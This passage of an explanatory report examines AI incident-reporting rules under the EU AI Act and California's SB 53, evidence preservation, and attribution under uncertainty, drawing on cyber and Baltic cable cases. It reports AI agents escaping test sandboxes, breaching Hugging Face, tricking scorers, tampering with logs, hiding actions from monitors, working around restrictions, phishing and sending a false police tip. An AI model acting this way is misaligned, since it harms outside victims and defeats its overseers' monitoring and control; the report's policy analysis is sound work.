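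Article 73 of the Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report incidents to national authorities. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that the Commission's draft guidance on this duty would count an indirect causal link. For example, a provider would have to report if its system misread a medical test and a doctor then made a harmful decision. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* objects that the draft assumes one system and one failure. That assumption fits poorly when hundreds of agents build on each other's discoveries. The Code partly addresses this problem by letting a provider combine similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the first.

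### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real, where catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
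3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring

The fourth kind of incident does not require a victim, but the deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois use the same definition. They object that a government needs the information before mass harm occurs, and that it would hear about a disaster of this size anyway. Their criticism is most convincing for stolen weights. A thief needs time to set up the model and use it, so any injury may come months after the theft, when a warning is much less useful. It may also be impossible to prove that the stolen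 copy caused the injury.

The two approaches give very different results for the kinds of interference an AI company is most likely to find in its logs:

| Event | EU Code of Practice | California |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the weights, and nobody is hurt | Report within five days | No report |
| Someone replaces a checkpoint with a poisoned one | Report if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | No report unless someone is killed or injured |
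| An employee sabotages a research run | Doubtful, because the Act exempts research before release | No report |
| A model hides its actions from its developer's monitors | No separate trigger | Report if the two further conditions are met |

California's law is stricter only in the last row. Neither law covers sabotage of training, although a company can lose months of work to it.

### Did OpenAI have to report the intrusion?

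Whether the intrusion had to be reported in California depends on the law's clause about deception, since the intrusion injured nobody. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, whereas ExploitGym measures hacking skills.

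When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Greenblatt and the other outside investigators have since found that the agents tried to trick the scorer and tamper with logs. That looks like deception of the developer, though a lawyer could argue that a test's scorer is neither a control nor a monitor.

The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider the intrusion too remote from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. A court could rule either way, so OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it had no duty to report. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

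OpenAI reported the incident in the EU, but whether it had to is disputed. One reason is that the agents did not obviously cause any of the harms listed in Article 3. They stole credentials and source code, which might count as serious harm to property, but the Act does not settle this. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding.

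The second dispute is about Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development of models before they go on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This reading fits the exemption's sensible purpose of letting researchers experiment on their own machines. But the text does not specify whether the exemption still applies when an exempt activity goes wrong. Punto Informatico notes that the official's broad interpretation could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

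*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, carried out roughly 5% of the activity. The Code treats a version with reduced safeguards as the same model, so OpenAI could hardly claim that its test version was a separate research project. If the unreleased model had acted alone, Hugging Face would have suffered almost the same damage, but OpenAI would have had a much better argument for the exemption.

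### When does a company discover an incident?

The Code's reporting period starts when a provider becomes "aware" of its model's involvement, and SB 53's starts upon "discovering" the incident. Under securities rules, the period starts when the company decides that the incident is material, and the company may not unreasonably delay that decision. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was more precise, starting the 72 hours when a developer learned of an incident or of facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred.

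For OpenAI, the choice of starting point would have moved a five-day deadline by nearly two months:

| What OpenAI's staff knew | Five days end |
|---|---|
| Late May: agents leave each other messages and reach the internet | Around the end of May |
| 27 June: a port sweep comes from an ExploitGym run | 2 July |
| 5 July: someone has administrator access to Artifactory | 10 July |
| 20 July: the agents were probably behind the Hugging Face breach | 25 July |

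A clock that started on 5 July would have run out the day before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI could not have reported that breach before it happened, so the natural date to start the clock for it is 20 July. The compromise of Artifactory was an earlier incident, and its victim was OpenAI itself. The responders had good reason to suspect the agents, since they revoked the agents' credentials and restricted what agents could request. It is unclear whether a break-in to a company's own test infrastructure is "serious", because the Code doesn't define the word in this context. If it was only a near miss, meaning a serious incident that could have happened but didn't, the provider has no duty to report it separately.

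A report on 10 July would not have stopped the tests. The AI Office could not yet enforce the rules, nothing in the Code would have obliged it to warn Hugging Face, and nobody yet knew that Hugging Face was the target. Writing the report would more likely have helped, because someone would have had to describe the chain of events and might have asked the people who had found the message board on 27 June.

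It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. If only senior managers can "discover" an incident, a company gains time when warnings are slow to reach them. But any odd alert could start a legal deadline if an engineer's observation is enough, and staff may become reluctant to write things down. The Code's test of reasonable suspicion is a workable compromise if it applies to the people responsible for incident response. A company can protect itself by recording its alerts, and the decisions staff made about them, in a tamper-evident log. Regulators could then check when the responders learned each fact, and the company could not later change the date without detection.

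### What to report and what to keep

A first report under the Code contains the incident's dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available material on the model's role, the company's response, and any recommendation to the authorities. Later reports add related patterns, such as near misses, and a root cause analysis that must cover the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. A provider that lacks some of this information, for example because its investigation is unfinished, must say so and still report by the deadline.

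The European Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

California requires much less. A report must include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer that learns more may amend the report but doesn't have to. Arnold and Llerena list questions about the Hugging Face case that such a report would leave unanswered, including how hard it was to escape the sandbox, how long detection took and whether there had been earlier warnings. The question about warnings turned out to be the most revealing, and OpenAI answered it voluntarily.

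To answer such questions, a company needs evidence that its own response could easily destroy:

| What the report has to explain | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|
| When it began and ended | Alerts, login records, and signed tree heads from before and after |
| The chain of events | Storage, network and key-release logs, and copies of affected disks |
| The model's role | The exact weights, transcripts, prompts, seeds and settings |
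| Which safeguards failed | Monitor output, configurations, and records of who let the activity continue |
| Who suffered harm | Lists of files and accounts that the intruder reached |

Investigators should make and hash these copies before anyone rebuilds a machine, and store the hashes where neither the intruder nor the response team can change them. The copying log should show who held each copy and when. Otherwise, someone can later claim that the responders altered the evidence.

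OpenAI's response shows how containing an incident can conflict with preserving evidence. When its staff rebuilt Artifactory in July, they wiped the agents' message board, though they had saved the old storage first. On 19 July a clean-up deleted software containers and storage volumes that the agents had created, 26 minutes before responders began to stop the tests. According to OpenAI, responders later reinstalled the compromised machines and moved the affected models' weights to restricted storage. Keeping the weights is unusual in an investigation, but without them nobody can rerun the model to test an explanation of its behaviour.

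The Code requires signatories to keep documentation of an incident for at least five years. The documentation need not include every raw log, so a company could comply with a well-kept summary. CISA's 2024 proposal for CIRCIA was more specific and would have required companies to keep log entries, network data and forensic copies for at least two years.

### When a contractor runs the test

Three AI companies had incidents in 2026 because of the same contractor. Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking skills, ran evaluations in which the models should have had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left the machines connected. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, describes the results:

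- Anthropic's models compromised three real organisations, mostly through weak passwords and unprotected services. In one case, Claude uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it.
- A model from OpenAI compromised a website that happened to share its name with the target in the exercise.
- Meta confirmed a further incident in August.

A spokesperson for Irregular called all the incidents "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but declined to say whether other clients were affected. This is a problem because if a shared set-up causes one client's test to fail, every other client needs to know immediately, and so do the organisations that their models may have attacked.

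SB 53 and the Code put the duty to report on the model's developer, so a testing firm has no deadline under either. A testing firm can also delay the developer's report, because the deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. If the firm takes three weeks to tell the developer, the AI Office may hear after nearly four. Data protection law addresses this by requiring a company that processes data for a client to notify the client of a breach without undue delay. AI developers can write a similar duty into their contracts with testing firms, including a deadline of perhaps 24 hours, an obligation to keep the logs, and permission for the developer to pass everything to regulators.

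Some evaluators have been more open. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In one, hackers who may have been seeking access to advanced models probed METR's systems in May 2026. After the other, METR tightened its credential rules and extended its monitoring. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online personas and sent phishing emails to real software developers during a test in which it was allowed internet access.

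Employees of a contractor can also report directly to the AI Office through its whistleblower tool, which is open to people with a professional connection to a provider. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that they can answer follow-up questions anonymously. Victims have fewer options. The AI Office's general complaints tool doesn't cover complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, and a separate channel is only for companies that build on such a model. A hacked company that neither works with the provider nor builds on its model has no formal channel for its complaint. In California, by contrast, any member of the public can report a critical safety incident.

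### Minor harm and late reports

Companies have so far decided for themselves when to disclose incidents, most of which have caused little damage. After one of OpenAI's agents breached the Australian government's portal for Medicare statistics, OpenAI waited a month before emailing a general public inbox. It has since apologised and said it should have shared its first findings before completing its internal investigation. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

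Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that Claude had also acted on real websites without permission, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, one of its models sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

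None of these events clearly met California's definition, and a false tip that ends up in a spam folder would be weak grounds for a five-day deadline. But often only the affected organisation can judge the harm. Anthropic could see that its model had submitted a form, but only the police could know whether an officer had acted on it. A duty to tell the affected organisation quickly would therefore be useful even where a report to a regulator would not.

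### Mandatory or confidential reporting?

The argument for voluntary reporting is that people are more open when a report cannot hurt them. Aviation relies on this for minor events. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and they usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. A public report about an AI company may also reveal a flaw that others can still exploit.

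Voluntary reporting, however, reveals only the incidents that companies choose to disclose. In July, KQED observed that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that other companies' silence was not evidence that they had had none. Meta and Google have since confirmed incidents. Arnold and Llerena add that voluntary reporting penalizes companies for being open, because those that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

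They propose a compromise in which the law requires short reports on many kinds of event, requires more demanding reports only for the worst, and protects trade secrets. In an emergency, a company would send a simple notice first and the details once it has contained the incident. They also warn that if the duty to report depends on what a company finds in its own risk assessments, the company could avoid reporting by looking less carefully, unless the law sets a minimum standard for those assessments.

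This arrangement seems better for stolen weights and for attacks on outsiders, where a delay harms people who have no other way of finding out. Near misses, by contrast, are numerous, harm no one, and are useful mainly for what other companies can learn from them, so confidential reporting would probably bring in more of them.

SB 53 already exempts reports from public-records requests. Officials are allowed, but not required, to share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The drawback of this confidentiality is that a company with the same weakness may not receive the report. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to warn vulnerable companies directly and to exchange reports across borders. The AI Act permits such exchanges with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement.

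### Who should investigate?

A company can investigate its own incident fastest, since it has the logs and knows its systems. OpenAI's report included embarrassing findings, such as the advice to let the 27 June test continue. But readers of a company's own report cannot tell what it chose to leave out.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. To find the causes, it wants outsiders to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Logs alone would not be enough, because they show what an agent did but not which part of its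 training made it likely to do it.

The Hugging Face investigation fell well short of that. Greenblatt and the other investigators disclosed that three people worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and that OpenAI chose the period they examined. OpenAI could also redact the report, although the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. The investigators still corrected the accepted account of the agents' motive, so even limited outside access was useful.

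A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the investigators also posted *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, directed the criticism at OpenAI alone. The commenter wrote that the company had demanded very restrictive terms and then took full credit for an independent investigation. For sufficiently severe incidents, the commenter wants the law to require access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. The board can demand evidence, decides what to examine and publishes its own findings. It also lets the airline and the manufacturer contribute their expertise, and an investigator of AI incidents would need such expertise at least as much.

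An investigator with such powers would still depend on what the company had kept. If nobody preserved the weights or the outbound records in the first days, a subpoena months later cannot recover them. The duty to preserve evidence should therefore begin with the first serious alert, before anyone has decided whether the incident must be reported or who will investigate it.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

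The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, though providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the questions, which covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports two requests to each company and dates the replies to 24 November.

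Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. However, a Commission spokesperson said on 4 December that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings in December or January. They say the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That would let it act without first proving that either company had missed a reporting deadline.

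Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. An open letter from several civil society groups, summarised by Uuk, urges the EU to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to verify what companies declare. The AI Office now depends heavily on companies' own accounts, as Hugging Face would have without its own logs.

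In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it does not need a reporting law. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. The FTC can examine whether a company's public statements about safety matched what its staff knew, and internal alert records would be obvious evidence.

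Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. A case over a missing report would be difficult while no incident clearly meets the law's definition. The attorney general could more easily sue a large developer for breaking its published safety framework or making a false statement about risk, which the law also punishes. The penalties are small, at most $1 million per violation, compared with an EU maximum of $600 million for a company with annual sales of $20 billion. New York's and Illinois's laws, which take effect at the beginning of 2027, set a shorter reporting deadline but use the same narrow definition.

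## How is responsibility assigned when the evidence is incomplete?

A company can report an incident before it knows who caused it, but dismissing an employee, winning a lawsuit or punishing a foreign government requires naming a culprit. Investigators are less likely to name the wrong one if they consider four questions separately.

| Question | Typical evidence | How the answer can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
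| Was it tampering or a fault? | Replays, hashes, hardware error histories | A saboteur imitated a failing chip |
| Which machine or account did it? | Login records, flow records, key releases | The machine was a relay, or the password was stolen |
| Who operated it? | Badge scans, recovered scripts, a suspect's devices | A colleague, an intruder or an AI agent used the account |
| Who ordered it, or is answerable for it? | Messages, payments, contracts, intelligence | The culprit acted alone |

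Doubt accumulates when each conclusion depends on the one before it. Suppose investigators are 95% sure that tampering occurred. If it did, they are 90% sure which account was used; if they have the right account, they are 80% sure who used it; and if they have the right person, they are 60% sure that a government gave the order. The chance that all four conclusions are right is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 41%.

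A party can also be answerable for an act it did not order. An employer may have to pay for what an employee did without instructions. Under international law, a state is generally responsible for a private group's attack if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A state that only tolerates hackers on its territory is at most responsible for failing to stop them.

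### From traces to a culprit

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty on three levels, whereas many people treat it as a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or don't. Technical analysts establish how the intruder got in and what they did. Operational analysts combine this with other information, such as the skills and preparation the attack required, and compare competing explanations. At the strategic level, senior analysts and leaders judge who was responsible and why, and decide how to respond. Uncertainty usually grows from the technical level to the strategic one, because a log may show exactly which flaw let an intruder in but can't show a motive.

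Investigators do much of this work by comparing an intrusion with earlier ones, since attackers reuse servers and code to save effort. Researchers concluded that whoever wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had also written a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared important code that was not widely available. Working hours can also help. According to a 2014 US indictment of five Chinese officers, the group's servers were set to go inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, which matched business hours in Shanghai. But schedules and the language settings on a programmer's computer are both easy to fake.

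Evidence of ability is harder to fake, at least for an attacker who wants to look stronger, though a strong attacker can still pretend to be weak. Building Stuxnet, for example, required detailed knowledge of one plant and access to centrifuges for testing the malware, which ruled out nearly everyone except a few governments.

Rid and Buchanan call the range of sources available to investigators the "aperture". In 1998 the United States discovered that spies had broken into military and research networks, and it named the set of intrusions Moonlight Maze. Investigators started with digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial images of suspected buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. The combined evidence pointed to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. An AI company has a much narrower aperture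 if it uses only its own logs, as Hugging Face found before OpenAI came forward with the other half of the evidence.

A person can link a machine to an organisation. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced the online name "cpyy" to a man whose photo album included a folder called "office". Details in the pictures led the researcher to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit. Some other security companies are sceptical of this kind of research, and a link to one person is rarely enough on its own to assign responsibility.

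Rid and Buchanan write that attribution is limited mainly by the availability of skilled investigators, the time they have, and the adversary's care in hiding traces. Victims also spend less on investigating breaches that cause no obvious damage. This is a particular problem for weight theft, because copying the weights leaves the originals intact.

Expectations can also mislead an investigation. A team that expects hardware trouble may keep replacing machines while a saboteur is at work, as ByteDance's engineers allegedly did for two months. Investigators who expect sabotage may instead suspect a person when the cause is faulty hardware.

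Publishing the evidence lets outsiders correct errors and helps other potential victims defend themselves, but it also warns the attacker. After the security company Kaspersky published a report on a Spanish-language spying operation called Careto, the operators dismantled it within an hour. Investigators should therefore copy whatever they can reach on an attacker's servers before they publish.

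### How sure is "likely"?

US intelligence agencies have fixed meanings for words of probability. These come from ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.)

| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
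| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts may also state their confidence, which differs from probability. Confidence depends on the quality and amount of evidence and how well the analyst understands the subject. Someone can have high confidence that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. An investigator might judge it very likely that an employee copied the weights but have low confidence in that judgement because the only evidence is a log that the employee could edit. To avoid confusion, ICD 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

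The directive also requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, discuss plausible alternatives, and explain what new information would change their minds. These rules grew out of the failed 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. According to the US National Intelligence University (NIU), that estimate was among those that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress demanded better practice in 2004, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007.

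ICD 203 doesn't cover purely law enforcement information, and it doesn't bind companies, but they could still use its table of probability terms. Company reports often use words such as "possible" or "linked to", which a reader can take to mean almost any probability.

### What a planted clue does to the odds

A worked example with invented numbers shows how much a conclusion can depend on whether someone planted the evidence. Suppose somebody has altered a library on a training cluster, and investigators consider two hacking groups, A and B, equally likely. They then find a tool that A often uses. The rule for updating the odds is

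new odds = old odds × P(clue if A did it) / P(clue if B did it)

If A would leave this tool behind with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.04, finding it favours A by 20 to 1. If A and B were equally likely to be guilty before the tool was found, the probability that A is guilty is now 20/21, or about 95%.

Now suppose there is a 0.3 probability that B, if responsible, would plant the tool to frame A. The probability of finding the tool if B was responsible rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.328. Investigators are now only 0.8/0.328, or about 2.4, times as likely to find the tool if A was responsible as if B was, and the probability that A was responsible falls to about 71%. With the same tool as evidence, the conclusion drops from "almost certain" to "likely" in the language of ICD 203.

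More clues don't necessarily strengthen the case against A. Three independent clues of this strength would favour A's guilt by 8,000 to 1 if nobody had planted them. But someone framing A may plant all three together. The chance of finding all three is then 0.8³, or about 0.51, if A did it, and just over 0.3 if B did. The ratio is 1.7 to 1, so the probability that A did it is 63%, lower than with one clue. A complete set is a little suspicious because real culprits don't always leave every trace.

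In 2018, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The file's header, which records the programming tools used to build it, exactly matched malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Kaspersky's researchers then noticed that the tools listed in the header did not fit the rest of the code, so someone had copied the header from the older malware. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) notes that American officials blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, which had also used North Korean internet addresses. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six GRU officers over this and other attacks.

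Good records make some clues harder to plant. If the clue is an entry in a log whose tree heads go to outside witnesses, B can't insert it after the fact. Suppose this cuts the chance of a successful plant from 0.3 to 0.02. The clue then points to A by about 13.5 to 1, and the probability that A is responsible is back up to 93%. B could still plant false evidence during the attack, before the log recorded anything.

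### How much certainty does a decision need?

Waiting for proof can be as costly as blaming the wrong person. Let M be the cost of not acting against a real culprit, and W the cost of acting against an innocent one. Acting is better if the probability of guilt, p, satisfies

p > W / (W + M)

If isolating a server for a day costs $1,000 and leaving an intruder on it would cost $99,000, a 1% chance of an intruder is enough to justify isolating it. Pausing a training run on 16,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour costs $32,000 an hour, so an operator would want stronger evidence or a greater danger before doing that. If punishing an innocent party would be nine times as bad as letting a guilty one go, punishment requires 90% confidence in guilt.

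| Decision | What has to be true | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | An intruder may control it | A few per cent can be enough |
| File an incident report | Under the EU's Code of Practice, a reasonable suspicion of the model's involvement | Often below 50%, with no need to name a culprit |
| Win a civil claim | The defendant's breach caused the loss | Usually more than 50% in English and American courts |
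| Convict a person | This person did it, with whatever knowledge or intent the offence requires | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, for which courts give no percentage |
| Impose sanctions | The target meets the criteria in the government's sanctions law | Varies, and the evidence may be secret |
| Retaliate against a state | That state ordered the attack or is answerable for it | No agreed figure, but high because a mistake could start a conflict |

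A company can act on the first two rows while the later ones are unresolved. It should prefer steps it can undo, such as suspending an account rather than dismissing its owner. It should not present a precaution as a finding, because an employee who lost access on a 5% suspicion is very probably innocent.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

Punishment is also meant to discourage the next attack, and mistakes in attribution weaken that effect. An attacker who expects to escape blame half the time faces only half the expected penalty. Baliga and colleagues show with a mathematical model that better detection often strengthens deterrence, but not always.

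The model has several possible attackers and one defender:

1. One of the attackers may get an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it.
2. The defender sees either nothing unusual or a signal that points, more or less reliably, to someone.
3. The defender calculates how likely each suspect is to be guilty, and retaliates against anyone for whom this probability is high enough.

An attacker goes ahead if the gain outweighs the added risk of retaliation. Only the added risk matters, because false alarms can bring retaliation even on a country that did nothing. A country that everybody blames anyway therefore has less reason to hold back.

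If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every incident and suspects the others less. The others can then attack more safely. Watching only the most aggressive attacker therefore makes it easier for the others to go unnoticed.

Baliga and colleagues show the danger of detecting more attacks without identifying them correctly. In their invented example, Iran retaliates only if it is at least 75% sure who attacked, and the possible attackers are Israel and Saudi Arabia. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, but one kind of signal always means a Saudi attack. Iran then improves its sensors and detects the Israeli attacks it had missed, but they give the same signal as those Saudi attacks. At the old rates of attack, that signal would now mean a Saudi attack only about 38% of the time, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia attacks more often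 as a result, which also makes the signals pointing to Israel less reliable. In the end, Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

Better evidence can lead to more attacks even when there is only one attacker. In another example, an alarm sounds after three quarters of attacks, and also a quarter of the time when there is no attack. The defender retaliates only if there is at least a 50% chance that an attack occurred, and the attacker takes a quarter of its opportunities. The defender then becomes able to find an unmistakable trace, such as a snippet of code, after one attack in four. At the old rate of attack, the chance that an alarm without the trace is real falls from 50% to 40%. The defender becomes reluctant to act on such alarms, and the trace appears too rarely to deter attacks by itself. As a result, the attacker now takes a third of its opportunities.

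In the model, deterrence always gets stronger when the defender reduces false alarms, catches more attacks whose culprits it can correctly identify, or improves detection without making identification worse. For an AI cluster, good records of hardware faults would reduce false alarms. An operator who can quickly rule out a faulty chip makes sabotage riskier, even without a new way to identify saboteurs.

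The model also explains why an attacker might pose as an aggressive state. The attacker gains most by imitating someone whom the defender already suspects and whose attacks are easy to recognise. North Korea fitted that description in 2018, after the hack of Sony Pictures and other operations.

*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) recommends that a government announce in advance that it will retaliate strongly when the origin of an attack is clear and show restraint when it isn't. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) studies a defender that can also signal its ability to retaliate, and finds that even noisy signals can sometimes deter an attacker.

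These results come from assumptions rather than data about real attacks. Baliga and colleagues assume that attackers know how well the defender can detect and identify them. If a government improves its methods in secret, the improvement can neither embolden nor deter attackers until they learn of it.

### The Baltic cables

Since 2023, several ships have damaged cables and a pipeline on the Baltic seabed with their anchors. The physical evidence in these cases is far better than in most cyberattacks, but courts have struggled to determine what the crews knew and have not established that any state ordered the damage.

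In October 2023 the container ship Newnew Polar Bear crossed the Gulf of Finland as telecommunications cables and the Balticconnector gas pipeline broke. Finnish investigators recovered an anchor near the pipeline and matched it to the ship, which was missing one. The Maritime Executive's *Trial to Begin for Chinese Captain Charged with Damaging Baltic Pipeline* (2026) reports that Chinese officials accused the captain of recklessness but never of intent. He denied damaging the pipeline. In November 2026, prosecutors in Hong Kong, where the ship was registered, dropped the pipeline damage charge because they could not contact several witnesses in mainland China, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong drops case against Chinese sea captain over Baltic pipeline damage*. PortNews' *Hong Kong drops Baltic gas pipeline damage charge against Chinese boxship captain* reports about $51 million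 in damage and a $510 fine for the captain for two safety offences. The withdrawal is not an acquittal, so no court has decided whether the captain was to blame for the damage.

On 25 December 2024 the tanker Eagle S, which had left a Russian port, dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometres and damaged five cables. The crew said they had not noticed, but prosecutors argued that the ship had slowed down and that its officers had failed to find out why. According to The Moscow Times' *Finland Dismisses Case Over Baltic Cable Cuts* (2025), the Helsinki District Court found that the anchor had fallen because its securing mechanism failed, and dismissed the case. Nobody discussed possible Russian responsibility at the trial.

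The dismissal depended on the phrase "incident of navigation" in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. After such an incident outside territorial waters, only the state whose flag the ship flies or the home state of the accused may prosecute. The ship was registered in the Cook Islands, and the officers came from Georgia and India. *Has the Eagle Landed?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the Helsinki Court of Appeal mostly overturned the decision in August 2026.

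*Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Finnish authorities contacted the Eagle S at 3:20 p.m., after the first cable had broken. The crew falsely replied that both anchors were up and secured, then sailed on and cut four more cables. The appeal court accepted that the anchor's fall could have been an accident, but held that the crew's actions after the call were not accidental. It sent the case back for a trial on the facts. The three officers have since left Finland, and the owners of the damaged power cable are seeking about €105 million from them.

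The case of the cargo ship Fitburg led to Finland's first conviction for damaging undersea cables, according to Blueconomy's *Finlandia, prima condanna per sabotaggio di cavi sottomarini*. On 31 December 2025 the ship dragged its anchor gear for about 130 kilometres, crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline, and damaged two of the cables. Helsinki Times' *Fitburg captain and boatswain sentenced to prison over Baltic Sea cable damage* reports that the anchor had been secure when the ship left St Petersburg, its lock still worked, and drag marks led back towards Russian waters. The court concluded that someone had lowered the anchor before the ship left those waters.

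Prosecutors did not claim to know who did it, but the court convicted the captain and the boatswain because both knew the anchor was dragging and let the ship continue, including for about two hours after the authorities called. It sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months. The captain's lawyers have said they will appeal.

The Maritime Executive's *Captain Pleads Not Guilty as China Prosecutes for Baltic Cable Damage* (2026) calls intent the common problem in these cases. The Finnish courts partly avoided this problem by asking what the crew did after being warned. That is easier to prove than why an anchor fell, because the authorities know when they called and what the crew answered.

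Experts and governments still dispute whether Russia was behind any of the incidents. Many politicians and experts saw a campaign of sabotage, but Russia denies any involvement. In August 2026 Martin reported that several European governments were increasingly confident that the breaks were accidents and not directed by the Kremlin. The later Fitburg verdict is evidence that the break in that case was not purely accidental, but it is not evidence that a state ordered it, because a captain might keep sailing to save time or to avoid blame for a damaged anchor.

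When a ship damages a subsea cable between data centres, reflectometer readings and ship tracks may identify the ship within hours. That is enough for the operator to reroute traffic and alert the coastguard, but the readings and tracks can't show whether anyone wanted to cut off the data centre in particular.

### Would states sabotage each other's AI projects?

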